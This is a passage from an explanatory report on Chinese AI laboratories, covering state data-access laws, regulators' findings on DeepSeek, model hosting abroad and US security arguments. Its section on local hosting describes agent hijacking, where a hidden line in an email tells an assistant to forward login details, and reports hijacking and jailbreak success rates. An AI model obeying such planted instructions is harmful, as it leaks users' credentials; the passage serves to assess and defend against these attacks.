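2. Officers give the company a notice that identifies the account. Article 35 of the Data Security Law requires the company to cooperate.
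3. The company hands over what it has. The Cybersecurity Law makes it keep network logs for at least six months, but a log of connections is not a transcript. If the company has really deleted the conversations, it has nothing to hand over except what remains in backups.
4. The company may argue that the request goes beyond what the case requires, or complain to a higher office. If it refuses and receives a fine, it can ask for a review of the fine and then sue. It cannot normally sue over the request itself in a criminal case, because Chinese courts do not accept administrative lawsuits about investigative steps that the Criminal Procedure Law authorises.
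5. The engineer almost certainly never finds out. The bureau can rely on the secrecy exception, and the company must keep the request secret.

The privacy law covers her even though she is German and lives abroad, because the company handles her data in China. But she cannot challenge a request for her data if she doesn't know about it.

If the CAC wanted the same conversations, it would have to use its inspection powers. Article 32 of the Cybersecurity Law allows information obtained through cybersecurity work to be used only for cybersecurity, so on paper the CAC could not collect chats during an inspection and pass them to an intelligence agency for an unrelated case. This gives the engineer little protection, because the state security bureau can ask the company for the chats directly.

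No public record shows a Chinese AI laboratory receiving or contesting such a request, but that would be expected whether the requests are common or rare. An older case gives some idea of the practice, though it involved an American company and predates the data and intelligence laws in the table. In April 2004 the Beijing State Security Bureau, relying on the Criminal Procedure Law, sent Yahoo's Beijing office a notice asking for the registration details, login times and some emails of an account belonging to the journalist Shi Tao. Shi had sent a website abroad a description of official instructions on covering the anniversary of the Tiananmen crackdown. Yahoo complied, and in 2005 a court sentenced Shi to ten years in prison.

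### Data abroad and models on other people's servers

China's ordinary data rules mostly don't apply when a laboratory's Singapore subsidiary stores the conversations of a user in Germany on servers in Singapore. The Network Data Security Regulations, in force since January 2025, cover data handled in China, certain foreign handling of data about people in China, and activities abroad that harm Chinese security or interests. The German user's conversations would normally fall outside all three categories.

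The intelligence law is less clear. A company incorporated in Singapore may not be one of the "organisations" in Article 7, but the article does cover its Chinese parent and any Chinese citizens on its staff. Article 10 lets intelligence agencies work abroad. *Kinas underrättelselag* (Carlsson, 2025), a Swedish brief on the law's consequences for companies, points out that several of China's security laws apply beyond its borders and define national security broadly.

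In practice, the bureau's access depends mostly on whether anyone in China can open the files. If engineers in Hangzhou have passwords to the Singapore database, the bureau can put pressure on them without sending anything to Singapore. If only staff in Singapore have access and the parent company cannot override them, the bureau has to persuade the parent to order its subsidiary to comply, which might break local law. European law, for instance, does not recognise a foreign authority's order as sufficient reason by itself to transfer personal data.

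If an unrelated American company runs a Chinese laboratory's model weights on its own servers in Virginia, an engineer's conversations with the model never reach the laboratory, so it has none to give a Chinese agency. The agency could ask the American host for them, but the host would have no duty to answer unless it also had a business or staff within reach of Chinese law. The engineer's data would instead be subject to American law.

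These cases assume the setup works as described. However, an app can send data to its parent company for error reports, and a host can forward some requests to the laboratory when its own servers are busy. Any data that reaches China this way falls under Chinese law, even if the main database is elsewhere.

### The argument over Article 7

Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, took the broad view soon after the law passed. He called the new obligations ill-defined and open-ended, and interpreted the law as a move from defending against foreign spies to supporting China's own spying. The text gives this reading some support, because it never precisely defines intelligence work, and Article 14 lets the agencies ask for any "necessary" help without providing for anyone outside the government to check that the help is necessary.

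The Beijing law firm Zhong Lun argued for a narrower reading of Article 7 in a 2018 declaration for Huawei, which was trying to persuade American regulators that its equipment was safe. The firm said the article requires help only with lawful intelligence work, and that Chinese law does not authorise the government to order a manufacturer to plant a back door. The phrase "in accordance with the law" supports this reading, as do the articles on rights and abuse of power. However, Huawei was the firm's client, and the declaration did not show that any company had used those limits to refuse a request.

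Another view is that the law changed little. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, a paper published by the Canadian intelligence service (Government of Canada), argues that much of the text puts existing practice in writing, and describes the law as the first official authorisation of Chinese intelligence work. The National Security Law of 2015 already required citizens and organisations to help the security agencies (translated by DigiChina, 2015).

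The legal scholar Donald Clarke objected to the Zhong Lun declaration in 2019 on different grounds. He argued that the important question is whether the Chinese government could make Huawei comply, and that Chinese courts would not stop the government from doing so. Jeremy Daum, who runs the translation site China Law Translate, made a related point in a 2024 essay on why the intelligence law doesn't matter. Daum thinks that foreigners read too much into Article 7, and that the weak outside checks on the Chinese state are a better reason for concern than the article's wording.

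The dispute over how broadly to read Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law has little bearing on chats stored in China, because the Data Security Law requires the company to hand them over even on the narrowest reading. The breadth of Article 7 matters more for help that no other provision clearly covers, such as fetching data from a foreign subsidiary or secretly changing a model's behaviour. The dispute is therefore relevant to a government deciding whether to let a ministry run a Chinese model's weights, but not to a foreign user deciding whether to type something confidential into a Chinese app.

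Clarke and Daum seem right that practice matters more than the text of the law, and the Yahoo case supports them. But their argument also weakens the case for citing Article 7 as proof of danger. If officials could obtain the data without the article, repealing it would barely reduce the risk, and its existence is weak evidence of how often officials ask for data.

### How American powers compare

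The US government can also secretly compel companies to hand over foreigners' messages. The main programme, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, makes American communications providers help collect the messages of non-Americans abroad. The original 1978 act generally required a court order for each target. Under Section 702, a special court reviews the categories of intelligence and the procedures, usually once a year, but does not approve individual targets. *A Brief History of Programmatic Collection Pre-Section 702* (Petrila, 2023) describes the section as critical to American foreign intelligence.

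The US CLOUD Act of 2018 also requires providers under American jurisdiction to produce data they control, even if they store it in another country. None of the Chinese laws is as clear about a subsidiary's data. The FBI can also demand some customer records, but not the contents of messages, by letter without a judge's approval.

If the Berlin engineer used an American chatbot, an intelligence agency might obtain her conversations without an individual warrant and without telling her. The bigger difference from China is that American companies can challenge orders in court and publish rough counts of the national-security requests they receive. In 2007 Yahoo refused to comply with orders under the law that preceded Section 702 and took its case to the surveillance court. It lost in 2008, after the government had asked for fines of US$250,000 a day, but the appeal ruling and papers from the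 case are now public. China has no comparable public record of legal challenges or request counts.

These protections are much stronger for Americans than for foreigners. The US surveillance court usually hears only the government's side, and a provider that loses must comply. Still, companies have a reason to object to a request because an independent judge sometimes rules against the government. Companies in China largely lack that reason.

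### The CAC's 2026 campaign

The state's routine use of its powers over AI companies is far more visible than its intelligence requests. On 30 April 2026 the CAC announced a campaign against AI misuse, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert (2026). Companies that broke the rules faced fines, deadlines to fix problems, suspension of their services and, in serious cases, referral to the police, as The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* reported.

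The first phase concentrated on AI products. Officials looked for models without the required filing, weak content filters, missing labels on AI-generated material, and data poisoning (planting material online so that models learn from it). By early July the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents and taken down nine open-source datasets, according to Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* (2026). In Zhejiang, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, officials made companies improve their models' filters and the safety of their training text.

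In its notice on the first phase, which the state news agency Xinhua republished, the CAC praises Huawei, Alibaba, Z.ai, MiniMax and DeepSeek for tightening their controls. DeepSeek, for example, had added software that looks for suspicious material while the company collects and prepares data. Digital Policy Alert's timeline lists the same five companies as "involved" in an investigation, which readers could easily take to mean, wrongly, that the CAC had punished them.

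The second phase focused more on what people made with AI, including fake disaster footage, impersonations and disturbing videos for children. By 2 September the authorities had removed over 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts, but only about 2,400 websites and apps, according to a second notice on Xinhua. The notice also reported stricter vetting of source text for ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie. The CAC partly masked the names of the apps it had punished, so outsiders cannot easily tell who made them.

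Neither notice mentions officials reading users' conversations. The campaign is good evidence that the CAC can change what a laboratory trains on and what its chatbot will answer. Little can be inferred from it about intelligence access, which other agencies would arrange in secret.

Chinese officials also enforce privacy rules against the laboratories. In May 2025 a national cybersecurity centre cited 35 apps, including Moonshot's Kimi and Z.ai's chatbot, for collecting more personal data than users had authorised or their services needed, according to the OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025). Beijing seems to want companies to collect less about Chinese citizens while keeping its own right to ask for whatever they hold. If it wanted only to maximise the data within its reach, it would have little reason to enforce these rules.

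### Whether the duties depend on the owner

The provisions in the table apply regardless of who owns the company. Depending on the provision, the duties fall on organisations and citizens, network operators, whoever holds the data, or anyone offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. A laboratory with no state shareholder has the same duty to answer a police request as one the state owns entirely.

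Foreign ownership does not remove the duty either. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned American companies that these laws give Beijing wider legal grounds to access and control data they hold in China, and may compel their Chinese employees to help with intelligence work. If American funds bought every share in Moonshot but left its servers and staff in Beijing, the same laws would still apply to its users' conversations.

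The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can penalise companies even when the state owns shares in them. In April 2026 it penalised CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina for failing to label AI-generated content, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026). All three apps belong to ByteDance, where the state already had a special management share and a board seat.

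Ownership can still affect the risk indirectly. A foreign parent may keep its data, encryption keys and administrators outside China, and it can more easily resist demands for data if most of its business is elsewhere. A founder whose family, employees and customers are all in China would find it much harder to refuse. A state investor might also make informal requests easier. To judge how exposed a conversation is to these laws, a user needs to know where the provider stores it, who can access it and where those people live.

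## Where users' data goes: technical tests and regulators' findings

DeepSeek and Moonshot state in their privacy policies that they store users' conversations in mainland China. Z.ai and Alibaba run their international chatbots through companies in Singapore. Outsiders can check whether a company follows its privacy policy only by testing the service or by relying on a regulator that has inspected the company. Most of the evidence concerns DeepSeek in early 2025, because researchers and regulators have examined it far more closely than the other Chinese laboratories.

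### A prompt's route through DeepSeek

Suppose the engineer in Berlin pastes a draft contract into DeepSeek's app and asks for a summary. Under the privacy policy that DeepSeek (2026) updated in February, the contract would travel like this:

1. The app sends the text to DeepSeek along with her IP address, device identifiers and some location data.
2. Hangzhou DeepSeek, the company that controls the service, receives everything directly in China. No European subsidiary handles it first.
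3. Other companies in DeepSeek's group may process the text for storage, security, research or "foundation model training". Outside contractors may also handle it on DeepSeek's instructions.
4. DeepSeek keeps what she typed for as long as she has an account, although she can delete chats in her settings.
5. DeepSeek may give the text to police, public authorities or copyright holders if it believes in good faith that this is necessary.

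The policy does not cover apps that other companies build on DeepSeek's programming interface. If the engineer used one of those apps, that company's policy would apply, and she might not know that DeepSeek's servers were processing her contract.

DeepSeek seems to have disclosed early on that it stores users' data in China. Christakis, in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, writes that the policy in force at the European launch omitted where the data went, and that an update of 14 February 2025 added it. But Tau (2025), in *DeepSeek could send sensitive user information to Chinese state-owned telecoms company*, had reported the disclosure nine days earlier.

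### What the other policies promise

| Service | Company responsible | Where it keeps conversations | Use for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek app | Hangzhou DeepSeek | Mainland China | Yes, with an opt-out for Europeans |
| Kimi app | Beijing Moonshot | Mainland China | Yes, after de-identification, with an opt-out on request |
| Z.ai chatbot | Jingsheng Hengxing, Singapore | "Generally" Singapore | Policy allows use to improve the service |
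| Z.ai programming interface | Jingsheng Hengxing, Singapore | Not kept | Only on the customer's instructions |
| Qwen Chat | Alibaba Cloud (Singapore) | Unclear | Yes, after de-identification |
| Qwen Cloud programming interface | Alibaba Cloud companies, including one in Singapore | Not kept by default | No |

Business customers get better terms than people who use the free apps. Qwen Cloud processes requests in memory and does not keep the text after answering, unless the customer uses a feature that stores the conversation. For Qwen Chat, Alibaba reserves the right to improve its models with "de-identified user content", according to Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*. De-identification usually means removing names and account details. That would do little to protect the engineer's contract if the text still named both parties.

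According to Moonshot AI's *Data Usage and Sharing*, Kimi users who don't want their data used for training have to write to customer support and prove who they are. Moonshot then has 30 days to register the opt-out, which covers the whole account, including old conversations. Moonshot does not train on data from companies on its business plan.

In its *Kimi Privacy Policy* (2026), Moonshot AI also promises not to send personal information out of China without the user's separate consent. If Anthropic is right that Moonshot forwarded customers' requests to Claude, Moonshot was not following the rule it now publishes. The policy lists cases in which Moonshot needs no consent, including national security, criminal investigations and instructions from government authorities. These exceptions match the Chinese law described in the previous section.

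Z.ai has its headquarters in Beijing. Its *Privacy Policy* (2025) lets it share users' data with affiliated companies, which the policy says are "typically" in Singapore. That wording allows for affiliates elsewhere, and users cannot tell from it whether an engineer in Beijing can open a database in Singapore.

In these policies, only the clauses on disclosure to investors could give someone access to users' data through buying shares. Z.ai may disclose personal data to an actual or prospective investor as part of a business transaction, and DeepSeek may do so in connection with a financing. Such clauses are common, because a buyer inspecting a company may come across customer records. No public evidence shows that any investor in DeepSeek's two funding rounds saw users' data, and the company reportedly gave them little information of any kind.

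### What the technical tests found

The most serious exposure came from a DeepSeek database that needed no password, and had nothing to do with the Chinese state. In January 2025 the cloud-security company Wiz mapped about 30 of DeepSeek's web addresses, checked them for unusual open connections, and found the database within minutes. It held more than a million log entries, going back to 6 January, with users' chats in plain text and secret keys to DeepSeek's systems. Anyone who found the database could have taken full control of it.

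DeepSeek secured the database promptly after Wiz reported it. Wiz had listed the database's contents without running more intrusive queries, so its report does not show how many people's chats were exposed or whether someone else had found them first.

A few days later, Feroot Security, a Canadian company, reported that it had deciphered heavily scrambled code on DeepSeek's web login page and found links to the login systems of China Mobile, the state-owned telecoms company. The code also appeared to collect detailed information about the user's device. The Associated Press asked two academics, Joel Reardon and Serge Egelman, to check, and both confirmed the links to China Mobile.

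None of them saw any data go to China Mobile when they logged in from North America. Reardon thought the code was probably active for some users or login methods. They did not test the mobile app. Neither DeepSeek nor China Mobile answered the agency's questions.

The code may have a fairly ordinary explanation. Chinese phone companies sell a service that confirms a user's number at login, and Kimi's policy describes such a "one-click login". If DeepSeek had bought the same service, China Mobile would learn which phone numbers had opened accounts but would not receive the conversations. Feroot's chief executive found it hard to believe that the code was accidental. It may well have been deliberate and still have served only to log in Chinese customers.

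The code was there 21 months before China Mobile appeared among DeepSeek's shareholders, so the timing weighs against a link between the code and the investment.

The American company NowSecure tested DeepSeek's iPhone app in the same month. It found that the app sent some registration and device data without encryption, and protected other data with an outdated cipher whose key was written into the app. Someone on the same Wi-Fi network could have read or altered the unencrypted data. NowSecure also saw data going to Volcano Engine, a cloud business owned by ByteDance. These results describe an early version of the app and are weak evidence about the version people install today.

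The newer Dragos test of MiniMax, described earlier, is a reason for caution about Z.ai's and Qwen Cloud's promises not to keep business customers' text. MiniMax said its security system had stored the planted links, and security tools at other companies could likewise copy data that the main product does not keep. No public test shows that this has happened at Z.ai or Qwen Cloud.

### South Korea follows the prompts to ByteDance

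South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, established more about DeepSeek's data than any other authority. DeepSeek sent Korean users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States between 15 January and 15 February 2025, according to RFA's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). The company did not ask users for consent, and its privacy policy at the Korean launch did not mention the transfers, as CADE's *Privacy violations* notes.

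Volcano Engine, one of the Chinese recipients, received the full text of users' prompts. DeepSeek told the regulator that it needed the transfers to improve the app's interface and security, and that Volcano Engine was legally separate from ByteDance. The regulator replied that these improvements did not require sending whole prompts, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025).

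DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February. On 10 April it stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine, and the Korean regulator told it to have the prompts already sent destroyed. The app returned at the end of April with an option for users to refuse to have their data used for training. China's foreign ministry responded that the government had never asked companies to collect data illegally. The Korean findings don't contradict that, since they concern one company passing data to another.

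ByteDance competes with DeepSeek and is not among its reported investors. ByteDance's cloud business received DeepSeek users' prompts because DeepSeek was using its services. The services a company uses are a better guide to where its users' data goes than a list of its shareholders.

An earlier Korean case did involve a shareholder. Kakao Pay, a Korean payments company, sent its customers' details to Alipay, a Chinese payments company and one of its largest shareholders. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the regulator ruled the transfer illegal and used the breach to justify the deletion of a model. But Alipay got the data under a business arrangement with Kakao Pay, through its role in processing payments for Apple. A large shareholding may make such arrangements easier to agree.

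### Italy, Berlin and the limits of European law

Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, blocked DeepSeek within 72 hours in January 2025 because the company had not given it enough information about how it used personal data. DeepSeek had argued that European law did not apply to it. According to Christakis, every European authority that considered this argument rejected it, because the law covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. The block was still in force a year later.

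Italy's competition authority separately had a smaller complaint, that DeepSeek did not warn users that its answers could be false. It closed the case after DeepSeek made binding commitments, according to Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026).

The Garante has also acted against American companies. It blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, until OpenAI changed what it told users. In July 2026 it ruled against Character.AI, an American chatbot company with no office in the EU. Among other failings, the company had left its privacy notice in English for more than a year after launching in Italian, according to Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children*. DeepSeek differed from both companies in refusing to accept the regulator's authority.

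In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner argued that DeepSeek was unlawfully transferring Germans' data to China, where the authorities might obtain it. She reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, but both declined to remove it.

Christakis thinks the commissioner chose the wrong legal ground. European rules on transfers apply when one organisation sends data abroad to another. When the Berlin engineer types into the app, she gives her data to the Chinese company herself, and the EU's own guidelines do not count that as a transfer. DeepSeek must still have a legal basis for using her data, keep it secure and answer her requests about it. On this reading, the strictest rules apply to a Chinese company only if it opens a European subsidiary. That follows from the guidelines, though it seems a poor result for European users.

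TikTok, which belongs to ByteDance, has a European subsidiary. Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined it €530 million in 2025 and ordered it to stop sending Europeans' data to China. Much of the case concerned staff in China who could open data stored elsewhere. Z.ai's policy leaves it unclear whether the same is possible with data on its Singapore servers. After a court ruling, the commission was reconsidering the ban on transfers, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026). The commission is also investigating the clothing retailer SHEIN over transfers to China and calls that inquiry a strategic enforcement priority, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap* (2026).

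DeepSeek cooperated much faster in South Korea than in Europe, where it appointed a legal representative only in late May 2025, after the Greek authority took action against it. Christakis attributes the difference to the Korean regulator's record of ordering companies to destroy models trained on unlawful data.

He also cites a 960% rise in DeepSeek's downloads as a sign that enforcement had little effect. This appears to be a US government count of downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing platforms, not of its app. If so, it is poor evidence that enforcement failed, because people can run a downloaded model without sending DeepSeek any data.

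### Carelessness, China and ownership

Wiz found an open DeepSeek database, DeepSeek's iPhone app used a weak cipher, and the company transferred Korean users' data without their consent. These failures would still have occurred if DeepSeek had moved to Toronto in 2024 with the same engineers and habits. American companies commit such breaches too. Canadian regulators concluded in 2026 that OpenAI had collected too much personal information, without proper consent, to train early versions of ChatGPT.

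The move would have changed who could demand the data. China's police could not have directly demanded conversations stored in Toronto, and prompts would probably have gone to a Canadian or American cloud company instead of Volcano Engine. A leak of the same size is therefore more serious when the recipient is in China, at least for users the Chinese state might want to watch.

Different shareholders would probably not have changed any of the findings about DeepSeek if the company had still been based in Hangzhou. Liang and his partners owned all of it in 2025, no state body held a share, and the Korean and Italian decisions were not based on who owned it.

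### When another company runs the model

The engineer's employer could avoid DeepSeek's and Moonshot's servers by running an open-weight model itself, but this is expensive for the largest models. Even the compressed Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, more than the roughly 1.1 terabytes of memory on a standard server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, so most businesses will probably rent the model from a cloud company.

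American hosting of Kimi grew quickly in 2026. In July, Microsoft's cloud customers could already use Kimi K3 through Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for others, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). Three people told Reuters that Moonshot was negotiating in August with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what those companies earned from K3.

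Amazon added K3 to Bedrock, its service for renting models, on 18 September. etnet's *【ＡＩ】亞馬遜官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi與海外雲廠商分成模式正式落地* (2026) reported that the revenue-sharing arrangement had taken effect with this addition. Microsoft (2026) announced an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 5 November. 观点新媒体's *月之暗面Kimi K3.1 Pro登陆微软Foundry 上下文窗口达100万token* (2026) reported that it was the first open-weight model Microsoft's cloud offered under revenue sharing.

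According to Microsoft, if the engineer's employer uses K3.1 Pro through Fireworks, Fireworks runs the model and Microsoft manages access to it. Two American companies handle her contract, and Moonshot has no technical need to see it. On Bedrock, Amazon applies the same access controls, encryption and audit records to K3 as to other models, according to Báo Mới's *Amazon Bedrock của AWS chính thức tích hợp mô hình Kimi K3*. But Amazon may process a request outside the region where the customer sent it, which matters to a company that has promised to keep data in Germany.

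The revenue-sharing terms could weaken this protection. One of the sources in Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* said that data access and the auditing of token use were still unresolved in August. If Amazon's customers spent US$1 million on K3 in a month, Moonshot's share could be as much as US$300,000. Moonshot would want to check the total, but it needs only token counts for that, not the text. "Data access" might also mean samples of real conversations, which Moonshot could use for training. The final terms are not public, so a customer with confidential data should ask the host what Moonshot receives.

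A model's country of origin also does not determine the nationality of its host. Alibaba's cloud offers K3 under a similar arrangement. Alibaba owns part of Moonshot, but it would receive the prompts of customers who rent K3 there even without that stake, because it hosts the model.

### What local hosting leaves in place

Running a Chinese model on servers in Berlin or Virginia keeps users' text away from China but does not change how the model behaves. The main public measurements of that behavior come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. CAISI downloads the weights of Chinese models and runs them on its own servers, so its results apply to people who host the models themselves.

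The risk that matters most for data is agent hijacking. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a mailbox. In a hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read:

1. The engineer's company runs DeepSeek's model on its own server as an assistant that reads and answers email.
2. A stranger sends an email with a hidden line telling the assistant to forward her login details.
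3. The assistant treats the line as an order and sends the details to the stranger.

Attackers can steal users' data by getting an AI agent to follow malicious instructions, even if no Chinese company receives the data. In its September 2025 tests, CAISI found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those based on leading American models. According to Christakis's summary, attackers got the DeepSeek model to try to send out users' login details in 37% of cases, compared with an average of 4% for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

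CAISI's later results suggest that this was a weakness in DeepSeek's training rather than something common to Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly known attacks, which delivered malicious instructions through emails, calendar entries and documents, hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software that searches for new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

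Jailbreaking is a different problem, in which the user tricks the model into helping with something harmful. In 2025 tests using a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Jailbreaking matters to a company that offers a chatbot to the public, but it doesn't leak the engineer's contract.

GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking but never refused to build working attacks on software when the task did not sound malicious. TechInformed reports that British and American government testers found the same gap in Kimi K3, which scored 32% on a test of building such attacks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2.

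These comparisons somewhat favor the American models. In the 2026 safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models with their developers' extra filters and GLM-5.2 without any. The results fairly represent what users get if they host GLM-5.2 themselves without adding filters, though a cloud company or a careful customer can add them. But anyone who has an open model's weights can train away its refusals, whichever country the model comes from.

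Political slant is also built into the model weights. In the 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The slant can vary greatly with the language of the question. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model from November 2025, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English.

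CAISI is not neutral. It is part of the Commerce Department, which also restricts chip exports to China, and the commerce secretary presented its DeepSeek results as proof that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI also published the favourable hijacking results for GLM-5.2, so its numbers are harder to dismiss as propaganda.

Loading the model files carries another risk, because although weights are only numbers and cannot contact a server, the software that loads them can. In its official settings for R1, DeepSeek asks users to let code that comes with the model run on their computers, according to the security firm HiddenLayer, which Christakis cites. Another firm, Protect AI, found nothing wrong with the official R1 weights but found copies modified by others that could run arbitrary code when loaded. More than 1,000 modified versions of R1 were available on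 Hugging Face.

A company can avoid most of this by downloading from the official source, reading the accompanying code and blocking the server's outgoing connections. Blocking connections would also stop a hijacked assistant from sending anything out. But it would stop the assistant from answering email too, so a company that wants an assistant to do such tasks has to accept some of the risk.

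## National-security arguments and restrictions based on ownership

American officials and lawmakers give four main reasons for restricting China's AI laboratories: Beijing could use foreigners' data for spying, shareholders or officials could influence a laboratory's decisions, the laboratories' models could help the Chinese military, and foreign money could strengthen a rival. Several of the resulting rules depend on who owns a company, but the concerns about data and military use would apply to a laboratory in Hangzhou no matter who owned it.

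In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China published a report that called DeepSeek a "profound threat" to American security. The committee found that DeepSeek's app sends Americans' data to China and that its model manipulates answers to suit the Communist Party. It also concluded that the company had very probably distilled American models and appeared to rely on Nvidia chips that the US government restricts.

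### Spying on foreign users

A chatbot's records would be useful to an intelligence service. People ask chatbots about their debts, illnesses and marriages, and they paste in contracts and code. An agency able to search millions of conversations could find everyone who mentioned working at a particular shipyard, then see which of them needed money. Chinese agencies can demand such records in secret, so foreign governments can't count on seeing proof before harm occurs, which gives them a reason to act on the possibility alone.

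The committee stated in its summary that DeepSeek funnels Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, but conceded later in the report that the extent of the transmission was unconfirmed. Its evidence was the login code Feroot had found, and the academics who checked that code saw no data going to China Mobile. The committee could have made its point without this claim because, according to DeepSeek's own privacy policy, the company stores conversations in China, where the police can ask for them.

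In June 2025, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek was already sharing user information and statistics with Beijing's surveillance apparatus, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. Most accusations concern what Chinese officials could do with the data, but this one is about what DeepSeek has already done, so it needs better evidence than an interview with one anonymous official who gave no example. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about its privacy practices, and China's foreign ministry did not respond either.

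Some lawmakers apply the argument to companies that may not be sending data to China. In April 2026 the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, and another House chairman launched an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI models. Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks* reports that Moolenaar, announcing the investigation, said Chinese AI companies could give Beijing the data they collect from Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. But Anysphere built its model on a base model from Moonshot, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. A company needs a base model's weights to train it further, so Anysphere could run the resulting model without sending Moonshot any data. The warning would be much stronger for a company that sends its customers' requests to Moonshot's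 servers.

### Steering by shareholders or officials

Owners can choose a laboratory's managers and influence which customers it serves and which safeguards it builds. This influence leaves few traces. A founder who knows what officials want may act before anyone gives an order. Outsiders would notice only that a model avoided a subject or that the company turned down a customer.

The committee looked for state influence in DeepSeek's corporate records. It found that Liang controlled the company through his majority stake in Ningbo Cheng'en. It also linked DeepSeek to High-Flyer through US$420 million of initial funding and shared use of 10,000 Nvidia chips. The signs of state influence it cited were DeepSeek's location in a subsidised technology corridor in Hangzhou, the military research of a professor who had taught Liang, and links to Zhejiang Lab, a state-backed research institute.

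None of this shows that an official has told DeepSeek what to do. Many companies take subsidies, and a professor's research is weak evidence about a former student's business. The ownership findings point away from state control, since they identify the founder as the person in charge and list no state shareholder.

Censorship is better evidence of steering, but the committee attributed it to Chinese law, which governs public chatbots in China regardless of their owners. The committee cited a test by the software company Promptfoo, in which DeepSeek's chatbot altered or suppressed its answers on 85% of politically sensitive topics. DeepSeek would still have to censor its answers if the National AI fund sold its 0.3925% stake in the company.

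### Military use

An army could use a general-purpose model to summarise intercepted messages, write software for drones or look for weaknesses in an enemy's networks. China tries to bring civilian technology into defence under its policy of military-civil fusion. A government that fears a war with China therefore has a reason to slow Chinese laboratories down, even if nearly all their customers are civilians.

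The official who spoke to Reuters said that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, and that this support went beyond access to its open models. The official also said that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and related organisations, and had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. Reuters could not verify the procurement data.

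Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* cites two studies of procurement by the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, documented dozens of PLA procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, analysed nearly 3,000 of the PLA's AI contracts and found that military-civil fusion creates regular routes from commercial laboratories to military users.

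A count of procurement records that mention DeepSeek can include both military use of its models and work the company itself does for the military. For example, a military college might specify a DeepSeek model for a system that searches its documents. A contractor downloads the weights, installs them on the college's server and collects the payment. DeepSeek earns nothing and may never hear of it. But if DeepSeek's own engineers adapted a model for a missile institute, the company would be a military supplier.

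The procurement studies are therefore good evidence that the Chinese military uses DeepSeek's models and much weaker evidence that DeepSeek helps it do so. The claim about services to research institutions would show direct help, but it depends on the anonymous official's account.

Military users can also adapt American open models. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA had built a military intelligence tool on Meta's Llama, but this did not make Meta a supplier to the Chinese military. Moolenaar made a similar point about unintended help in January 2026, when he wrote that Nvidia's technical assistance had helped DeepSeek improve models that the Chinese military later used (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*).

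American laboratories also work for their country's armed forces. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to US$200 million each. The US government objects to Chinese military AI mainly because China's military is a potential enemy, and changing a laboratory's shareholders would not resolve that objection.

### Foreign money and foreign chips

The outbound investment rule reflects a concern that Americans who fund China's laboratories could be paying for weapons that threaten their own country, because the laboratories may end up helping China's military. However, DeepSeek's and Moonshot's fundraising suggests that Chinese and other investors can replace most of the American money.

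American chips have probably mattered more to DeepSeek than American capital. The committee relied on an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips: 30,000 H20s and 10,000 each of the A100, H800 and H100. It stressed that tens of thousands of these were "currently restricted", but many were legal to sell when DeepSeek or High-Flyer could have bought them. High-Flyer bought its A100s before the ban, and Nvidia designed the H800 and H20 to comply with the export rules at the time.

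Only the 10,000 H100s would clearly suggest that DeepSeek had got round the controls. Three sources told Reuters that the company had H100s acquired after the ban, but Nvidia said its review had found only lawfully acquired H800s.

Some lawmakers also want to restrict public shareholdings. After the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, the House committee called for American exchanges to delist any companies on that list, according to WKYU's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD as aiding Chinese* (2026). Delisting would mainly hurt existing shareholders.

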